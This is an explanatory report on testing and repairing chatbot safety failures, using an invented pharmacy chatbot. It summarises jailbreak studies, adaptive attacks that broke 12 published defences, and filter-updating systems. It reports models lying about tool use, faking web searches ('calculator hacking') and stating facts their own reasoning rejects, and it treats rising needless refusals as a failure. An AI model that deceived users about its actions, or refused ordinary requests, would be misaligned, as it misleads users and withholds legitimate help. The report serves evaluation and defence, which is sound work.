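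### How many conversations a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, small samples differ by chance. To compare two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, a team needs roughly this many independent attempts per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (the power). Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 attempts per version. If the team used the imperfect judge described above without checking its flags, the reported rates would be 6.7% and 8.4%, and the team would need about 3,790 attempts per version.

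At 40 conversations a week, spread equally over all topics, the pharmacy would need more than six months to collect 1,140. Unless it runs more, it will notice only large changes.

Rewording one attack doesn't produce many independent ones. The 400 conversations about the fever syrup, for example, were variants of only twenty originals. If the chatbot misunderstands one original, it will probably fail several of its variants too. Statisticians approximate the loss of information by dividing the number of attempts by:

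1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of variants per original, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 20 and r = 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the 400 conversations give about as much information as 60 independent ones. Running more variants of the same 20 originals would add little, so the team should write more originals.

The uncertainty calculation should also keep each family of variants together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows how to do this. The study drew whole papers at random, with replacement, until it had as many as in the original sample, varied the judge's error rates at random within their uncertainty, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as its interval. The pharmacy could draw its original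 conversations in the same way, each with all its variants, although twenty originals would give only a rough interval.

Testing many topics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the chatbot has not changed and the team compares 20 independent topics at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter level of 0.25% per topic brings this back to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 2,170 attempts per version in each topic. The pharmacy can't run that many. It should choose one main comparison beforehand and check any other jump by repeating the test in that topic with new conversations, because the old ones would still include any chance failures that made the topic stand out.

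Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look significant also produces too many false alarms. Some methods allow for repeated checks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue that evaluators should use these methods instead of fixing the sample size in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a tool from AISI that stops testing once the estimates are precise or stable enough. The paper reports that this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. The tool stops less readily when rare successes matter, so a red team looking for rare failures may save fewer trials.

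### Severity, expert time and needless refusals

An attack success rate counts every failure equally. A model version that omits "take with food" ten times looks worse than one that doubles a baby's dose once. A weighted score would require deciding how many omitted reminders equal one overdose, and any such number is hard to defend, so the team should report the number of failures at each level of severity.

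The time experts need to achieve a first success measures how much work an attacker has to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, here about biological misuse. On the first model, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. On the second, they needed over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new method. Because they succeeded on both models, a 100% success rate for each would not have shown this improvement.

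The figure applies only to the kind of misuse tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, Davies (2025) contrasts about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The time also depends on the testers' skill and luck, and on which methods are already public. The institute cautions that getting a model to comply may not indicate real risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

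*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort in money. It estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. A jailbreak counted as universal in a field, such as chemistry or cyber, if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in that field. In July 2026, $58 was enough to find one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. It assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and held back some of its attacks.

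Skilled people had more success against GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, which may explain part of the difference from FAR.AI's result. OpenAI also reports using over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, but this figure doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find one.

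A model that refuses everything would score well on all of these measures, so the team also has to count the legitimate requests that the chatbot refuses. Oathout and colleagues write one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Counting both kinds of error can reveal an improvement that neither count would show alone. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on one benchmark with Claude Opus 5, down from 42%, while the model's measured resistance to attack changed little.

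### A specimen monthly report

The figures below are invented. The pharmacy released version 8 of its chatbot on 1 November and did not change it again that month. The 160 conversations in the first row cover all topics equally. Each starts from a different situation and runs once. A pharmacist read every flag. In a separate check, the judge caught 54 of 60 known failures.

| Measure (English only) | October, version 7 | November, version 8 |
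|---|---|---|
| Conversations spread equally over all topics | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged by the judge | 14 | 16 |
| Confirmed by a pharmacist | 6 | 9 |
| Severe failures among those confirmed | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated failure rate, with 95% interval | 4% (2–9%) | 6% (3–12%) |
| Failures found in 1,440 searches of weak topics | 55, from 4 causes | 62, from 6 causes |
| Stored tests that failed at least once in five tries | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
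| Everyday questions wrongly refused | 5 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| Expert time to the first severe failure | 4 hours | 11 hours |

Version 8 has at least six faults to repair, and two old failures have returned. A pharmacist has confirmed these, so the team can act on them without a statistical test. Version 8 may still fail some of the other 78 stored tests, because a test that fails 10% of the time would pass all five tries 59% of the time.

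The results can't show whether version 8 is less safe than version 7 or equally safe. If nothing had changed, a gap at least as large as the one between six and nine failures would appear about 60% of the time. If the failure rate had doubled from 4% to 8%, a test with samples of this size would miss the change about two times in three. The 62 failures in weak topics don't give a failure rate, because the attacker deliberately searched for failures. The longer expert time is encouraging, but it comes from a single campaign per version.

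The increase in needless refusals is more likely to be real. The team asked both versions the same 300 questions, and version 8 refused eight that version 7 had answered, while the reverse happened once. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But this is one of several comparisons in the table, so the team will try 300 new questions before it edits the chatbot's instructions.

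The table doesn't cover Urdu or Polish, which have their own reports. It also can't show how many customers received a wrong answer in November, because the pharmacy's team and its attacker chose the questions.

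## Fixing a failure and checking that the fix holds

Version 8 of the pharmacy's chatbot has at least six faults to repair. Suppose the most serious is the one the pharmacist noticed earlier, when the chatbot gave a dose of fever syrup for a child already taking a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. The team can choose from five kinds of repair. The times in the table are estimates for the pharmacy.

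| Repair | Time needed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | An hour | Cases that the model recognises as the ones described | Longer conversations, and other instructions may lose force |
| Add or retrain a filter | A day or two | Messages that resemble the filter's examples | Blocks harmless questions in similar words |
| Narrow the permissions | One to three weeks | Every route to the blocked action, whatever the wording | Legitimate tasks that need the action fail too |
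| Retrain the model | Months, and only the provider can do it | Every product that uses the model | Unrelated behaviour may change, so everything needs retesting |
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes to switch off, months to replace | Every failure of that feature | Customers lose the service |

An instruction to ask about other medicines before giving a dose would help the same day, but the chatbot might then also question a customer who wants hand cream. It would be more dependable to let the chatbot quote only doses that come from a separate program, which checks the ingredients of every product the customer has named and returns no dose if two products share an ingredient. This would prevent the model from making up a dose, though it could still misunderstand the parent.

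Withdrawal comes last in the table because replacing a service takes so long, but it is often the right first step. Within minutes, the chief pharmacist can stop the chatbot from giving children's doses, if someone has built a switch for that. A parent who writes at two in the morning, when no pharmacist is on duty, then can't get a dose from the chatbot or ask a pharmacist for one.

### Rapid response

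Filters are quick to update, so some developers now watch for successful jailbreaks and block each new kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a filter that stops them all. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when defenders have seen only one example of each kind.

The researchers used six known kinds of jailbreak against three models. For each kind, they had a language model summarise how an example worked, then make 1,000 attempts at writing similar attacks with other harmful goals. They trained a filter on these variants and on ordinary questions, and set its threshold so that it blocked about as many ordinary questions as before.

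The filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6% for altered versions that it had not seen in training. Using the generated variants lowered the average success rate over both groups from 12% to about 1.3%. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the familiar kinds of attack, but its effectiveness dropped much more than the filter's on the altered versions.

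The filter refused few harmless questions, but its training and test questions came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so it might refuse more elsewhere. The researchers had also chosen the altered attacks beforehand. A real attacker would see the old method had stopped working and look for a way around the new filter, which is harder to defend against.

Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits harm that builds up over many attempts. A fraudster who needs hundreds of messages may lose access before he has earned much. But a single answer with the wrong dose can poison a child, so the pharmacy can't wait to collect examples of wrong doses before training a filter on them.

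### Rapid response in a working product

The most detailed evidence since then comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter for other companies' AI products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor has updated the filter since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. A program checks these and keeps mainly those that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence. Training takes another six hours. A full round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

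The harmless examples matter because a filter can block harmless requests as well as miss harmful ones. Before its updates, Sangfor's filter caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. When requests used a new kind of role play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the updates, it caught 99% of the harmful requests in the gambling test and 98% in the role-play test, and blocked less than 2% of the harmless ones in both. Even a 1.5% rate would be a nuisance in a busy service, which would wrongly refuse 150 of every 10,000 harmless messages.

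Sangfor decides whether to release an update by its F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + a)

Here c is the number of harmful requests caught, m the number missed and a the number of false alarms. If a filter catches 95 of 100 harmful requests and raises five false alarms, its score is 190/200, or 95%. An update must score at least 95% on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Both are measured on examples held back from training.

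This rule is good, but it compares each version only with the one before, so the filter's score on an old threat could fall by 5 points in each of five updates, 25 in all, without blocking a release. A fixed minimum score for every old threat would prevent that. In practice, after the last of six updates, the filter still scored at least 96% on all six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail.

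The filter's developers report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in about two months. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, and the models that write the training examples handle such languages badly. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, while the pharmacy's chatbot mostly fails later in a conversation. All these figures are the developers' own, and the main tests use customer traffic and three published attacks, not an attacker trying to beat the latest version.

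Other defences are also limited by how they find new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its filter reached its best performance against a new jailbreak after a median of two training steps, and never more than 38. But the filter learns only from requests that look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on false claims in ordinary prose, it detected nothing unusual and never adapted. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for public collections of jailbreaks, for instance every week or month, and favours popular ones. This search can find only published attacks.

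Faster repair also helps less if detection is slow. If weekly tests take 10.5 days on average to find a flaw, as in the earlier example, cutting repair time from 65 hours to 20 shortens total exposure only from 13.2 days to 11.3.

### HaloGuard's seven-day cycle

Sangfor waits for new attacks to reach its customers or appear elsewhere, while Astroware AI, a US company, rewards outsiders for inventing them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight filter that checks requests before they reach a model, and a weekly competition to improve the filter.

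For the first four days, the filter stays the same, and anyone can attack an agent it protects. Model judges score each attempt to get harmful content as a full success, a partial success or a refusal. For attempts to steal secrets, the company plants fake passwords and keys in the agent's environment, and an attack counts only if the agent reveals one of them exactly. This prevents a judge from accepting a plausible password that the agent made up. Rewards depend on quality and novelty, and a program removes near-copies of earlier attacks.

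During the other three days, the company selects the useful successful attacks and retrains the filter on them. The next round of attackers then tests each new version, but only in English and encoded forms of it, so a week without successful attacks would be little evidence that the filter works in Urdu.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) add a second filter that checks the model's answer as it appears. They assign each successful attack to the filter that should have stopped it. If the request was recognisably harmful, it becomes training material for the first filter. If the request looked acceptable but the answer turned harmful, that answer and a safe answer to the same request become training material for the second.

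Neither *HaloGuard 1.0* nor *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a measured gain from one cycle to the next, though the first lists a curve of these gains as future work. A fall in attackers' success rate would also be hard to interpret, because the best attackers might have lost interest. The company could find out whether the filter had improved by randomly assigning each new attacker to last week's version or this week's and comparing their success rates.

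Lenin and colleagues do report the effect of one large repair outside the weekly cycle. The second filter's average F1 score on six public test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. But the developers based the repair partly on the filter's mistakes on those same six sets, so the comparison favours the repaired version, even though they removed exact copies and near-duplicates from the training data. On one of the sets, the share of harmful answers the filter missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%.

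In an earlier, less successful attempt, the developers had relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar harmful ones. This halved the false alarm rate but also reduced the share of harmful material the filter caught by 17 percentage points, apparently because the filter had learned to treat whole topics as safe. After that, the developers paired every safe example with a similar harmful one.

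### Building a regression suite

The pharmacy can use twins in its regression suite too. Alongside the conversation about the syrup and the cold remedy, the team stores one in which the cold remedy contains no paracetamol and the chatbot should give the dose. If a repair makes the chatbot refuse both, the team learns this from the twin the same day. The team still needs the everyday questions to check subjects unrelated to the fault.

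Each stored test should check what matters, such as whether the chatbot gave a dose, not the wording of the answer. The team should also record how often the old version failed each test. Suppose 24 conversations failed the one time they were run, but each would fail only one time in ten if repeated. If the team reran them once after a repair that did nothing, about 22 would pass. The team should therefore run each failure repeatedly on the old version before changing anything, then run the old and new versions side by side.

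An experiment by Lenin and colleagues shows how a test can overstate the success of a repair. They tested their filter on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful. After an early round of retraining, the share of pairs it classified correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 score on the six public sets rose by only 0.16 points. The two answers in each training pair had come from different models, and the developers think the filter had partly learned to tell the models apart.

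To guard against this, the pharmacist keeps about a third of the tests hidden from the engineers and any training program. She divides the tests by original conversation, so that all variants of a conversation stay in the same group. If a new filter passes all 12 visible tests of a fault but fails three of six hidden ones, it has probably learned the examples without fixing the cause. The pharmacist should tell the engineers that the fault persists, but not which hidden conversations failed. If they need to see one to find the cause, she moves it to the visible group and writes a replacement.

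If the team only adds tests, the suite becomes slow and fills with obsolete ones. The team can retire a test if the feature is gone, if another test covers the same cause, or if the medical advice behind it has changed, in which case a corrected version replaces it. A recall is a poor reason to retire a test about a syrup, since parents may keep the bottle for years. A test that has passed many times can still be useful, because a new model can bring back an old mistake. The team can move such tests to an archive and run them only when the provider replaces the model.

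### Why passing old tests is weak evidence

Every test in the suite comes from an attack made before the repair, but an attacker can adapt to the repaired system. *The Attacker Moves Second* measured the effect of such adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere then tailored attacks to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

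| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks for tampering | 2 | One failed in every case; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Two of the defences based on instructions had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and one based on training had let through 2%. These rates were accurate for the attacks in the set but didn't predict what would happen once somebody tried to beat the defences.

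The researchers deliberately used large computing resources, and when their program attacked filters, it could see each filter's confidence score. The rates therefore show that the defences can be broken, but give little evidence of how much time or money an ordinary criminal would need. The tests also differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. The researchers still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers, though combining several filters did not stop the researchers' own attacks.

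People did even better than programs. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario. When the researchers compared the two on a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% and the people in all of them. A repair that has held up only against the pharmacy's automated attacker may therefore fail against a determined person.

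None of the 12 defences took away a tool or an access right. Limits of this kind, such as the stock agent's block on unknown email addresses, still hold when an attacker fully controls the model. The attacker may find another route, but can't get past the limit just by rewording the prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats its filter as one layer and expects the application to add others, such as tool permissions and limits on the number of requests.

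Retraining may hold up better if the attacker keeps learning at the same time, as OpenAI tries to arrange for its Atlas agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that in research on image recognition, only that kind of training produced lasting gains. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a target and a judge in turn. The target earned 1 point for a safe and helpful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe answer. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on their largest model had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public test set and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another.

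Scores on four tests of reasoning and following instructions changed by less than 3 points, but none of those tests measures needless refusals. The safety tests used fixed sets of requests, so Tan and colleagues have not shown that the model would resist a new attacker who studies it.

### When to close a finding

Teams often close a finding when the original conversation passes, which is the easiest condition to meet. The pharmacy should require five conditions, and someone other than the engineer who made the repair should confirm that they are met. The table applies the five conditions to the paracetamol fault, again with invented numbers.

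| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The original case is fixed | The old version fails 11 of 30 tries and the new one none |
| New variants are fixed | A second pharmacist writes 60 conversations after the repair, and none fails |
| A fresh attacker has tried | A tester who did not work on the repair spends two days trying to get round it |
| Legitimate use is unharmed | Needless refusals are no more common among the harmless twins or the everyday questions |
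| Somebody is watching real use | For four weeks, pharmacists read every real conversation that names two medicines |

Sixty clean results are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, or higher if the conversations resemble one another, which is one reason to keep monitoring afterwards. The fresh attacker should know how the repair works. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends telling human testers about the defences, since a real attacker may work them out. The record should state how long the attacker tried, because an hour without success is much weaker evidence than two days without success.

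Suppose the pharmacy starts with the new instruction and then builds the program that compares ingredients. The first two conditions hold. The tester mentions a Polish cold remedy on her second day, and the chatbot gives the dose because the program has no data on that brand. The engineers add foreign brands and make the program return no dose when it can't identify a product. The tester finds nothing more, but the chatbot now refuses to give doses to parents who misspell a common medicine. The fourth condition fails, so the engineers have the chatbot suggest the likely name and ask the parent to check the packet. Because this changes the repair, the team checks the first four conditions again before the four weeks of watching begin.

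Until all five conditions hold, the monthly report lists the fault as contained and names the temporary measure. If no repair passes, the chief pharmacist must either withdraw the feature or accept the risk in writing and set a date to reconsider it.

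## Forecasting failures before launch

A test before launch can predict later failures in three senses. It may reveal the kinds of failure that users later meet. It may rank failures by how common they will be, or versions by how badly they will do. And it may estimate how often a failure will happen, for example 40 wrong doses per 100,000 conversations. A test can succeed in one sense and fail in another. When the pharmacist noticed that the syrup and the cold remedy both contain paracetamol, she found a real kind of failure, but she couldn't tell how many parents give a child both.

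Ordinary red teaming is designed for finding, and its failure rates depend on where the attacker looks, as CART's did. The failure rate in real use is a sum over all kinds of conversation:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of real conversations of this kind × failure rate within this kind)

Suppose the team tests 500 conversations about children who take two medicines and 500 about everything else. The chatbot fails in 25 of the conversations about two medicines and in one of the others, so it fails 2.6% of the tests. If only 1% of real customers ask about two medicines for a child, the expected failure rate in use is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.25%. The team has to get that 1% from real conversations, because the tests don't measure how often customers ask about each topic.

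The tests within each kind must also resemble what customers write, and an attacker that keeps revising a message until it works does not produce such tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming finds extreme failures but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

### What a clean result rules out

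Even tests that resemble real use provide little information about rare failures. If a chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So if a test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n.

| Representative conversations without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 10 million conversations |
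|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, make the same calculation for their own sample of 100,000 conversations. A pharmacist who spent three minutes on each conversation would need 150 hours to read the 3,000 in the top row. If a judge read them instead and missed half of all failures, the highest possible rate would double.

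### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Usually testing has already turned up several kinds of failure, the team has dealt with them, and the worry is about what hasn't appeared yet. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for this in 1953, now called the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / conversations read

If pharmacists have read 2,000 real conversations and found 12 kinds of failure, six of them only once, the estimated chance that another conversation contains a new kind of failure is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, about 300 of the next 100,000 conversations would contain a kind of failure not among the 12.

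A team that recalculates this number every day and stops as soon as it looks good will tend to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the team checks it. They explain it with a gambler who bets, at every trial, that this chance is below some limit. He loses money when a new kind of failure appears and gains a little when none does. Once he has won enough, luck is no longer a plausible explanation for his winnings, and testing can stop.

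Li and colleagues tried this on 4,961 sessions of real coding agents, whose failures a model had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is a weak assurance for so much testing. A variant that uses a cheap judge and checks only some of its verdicts reduced the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

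The result also depends on how finely the failures are sorted. New kinds soon stop appearing if all wrong doses count as one kind, but they keep appearing for years if each pair of medicines counts as its own kind. The bound also does not account for severity, so a forgotten greeting counts as much as advice that poisons a child.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a request a hundred times may comply on the next try, so recording only whether the request worked loses information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each request's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both have failed to produce the behaviour so far, but one with a p of one in a thousand is much closer to being a problem than one with a p of one in a billion.

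With more requests, the most dangerous one among them tends to become more dangerous. To forecast how fast, the researchers convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The researchers take the ten highest-scoring requests in the test and, for each, calculate the share of all test requests that score at least as high. They fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares, then extend it to shares too small to appear in the test, such as one request in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

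The invented example below uses two points to show the arithmetic. The worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000.

| Requests | −log p of the worst request | Score | Probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | About 0.2% |
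| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | About 1.7% |

The score rises by 0.41 with every tenfold increase in requests. Extrapolating the probability itself, which grew a hundredfold between the two measurements, would have forecast 1% at 10,000 requests and certain failure at 100,000. Extrapolating the score avoids a forecast of certain failure, because p stays below 1 however high the score goes. At 1.7%, anyone who found the worst request would succeed about once in 60 tries.

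Risk can also build up across many requests that are each unlikely to succeed. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

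To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, not the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Its forecasts of whether the worst request would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that requests after launch come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Both assumptions may hold for questions from worried parents, at least until a product recall changes what they ask. Determined attackers will adapt, and a line fitted to the scores of a fixed set of attacks would not have predicted the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The method also fits its line to only ten requests, so a different test sample can shift the forecast considerably.

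### Cheaper estimates of rare answers

An elicitation probability of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 answers to observe even once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the change. The estimate is the average, over all sampled answers, of:

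h × (probability that the real model writes this answer / probability that the unsafe version writes it)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the unsafe version writes 200 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to write each of those 100. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then 100 × 0.001 / 200, or 0.05%. At that rate, the real model would write one harmful answer in every 2,000 on average.

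On five small open-weight models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries per request. Ordinary rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

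The method needs the model's weights, so the pharmacy could not use it on its provider's model, though the provider could. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that don't reason before they answer.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. They measure how often answers exceed a moderate level of severity, then how often those answers exceed a higher level, and multiply the shares. If the share is one in ten at each of three stages, the estimate is one in a thousand. They have tried this only on answers that are far too long or repetitive. Their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

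### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a huge supply of recent real conversations, which these methods lack. In June 2026 it published a study of deployment simulation, which estimates how often an unreleased model will misbehave by replaying past user conversations through it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pick user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any new kinds to its list. A GPT-5 model with fixed grading instructions then counts how often each kind on the list occurs, and that count is the forecast. After launch, the same grader marks real conversations with the new model to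 check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour it tracked, 11 were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were misconduct, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, the coding product and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

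OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports several encouraging results. OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual test in 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly forecast a rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test did so in seven (54%). Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

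The usual test was a stored set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* calls them "standard tests", but nobody in the comparison was attacking the new model, so the 54% doesn't measure how well a live red team would have forecast the changes. Three of the stored set's six misses concerned extremism, where it had found no failures in any version and so could not predict a rise or a fall. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the stored prompts got seven.

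### No better than assuming no change

Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of failures would have been if the forecast were true. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

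The simulation's forecast was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Someone deciding whether to launch a model doesn't yet know which rates will change that much, so they can't tell which forecast to trust.

The correlation of 0.91 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so any forecast that preserves this order will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

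The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual rate | GPT-5.4, simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
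| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7 cases, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

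Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, also provides the study's best evidence about finding new failures. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before launch, but they ran the audit after launch, when they already knew about the behaviour. They know of no other new kind of misconduct in the ChatGPT conversations from those launches, so the study can't show how many new kinds such an audit would usually catch.

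An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misconduct. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of conversations, assuming the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

To explain the large errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance, but this one didn't for several behaviours. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was the separate software it used to generate the replies, and has since dealt with that. Any improvement in the forecasts can be confirmed only with later models.

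### Who set and marked the test

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 went through three versions. The table gives the p-values for tests of whether the simulation is more accurate than each alternative.

| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against the stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before launch | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after launch but before the team looked at the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
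| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made entirely before launch, and they were not significantly better than either alternative. In April, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors, which had both made the simulation look better by comparison. Williams and colleagues explain this and say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation. In its announcement, OpenAI simply calls the forecasts "pre-registered".

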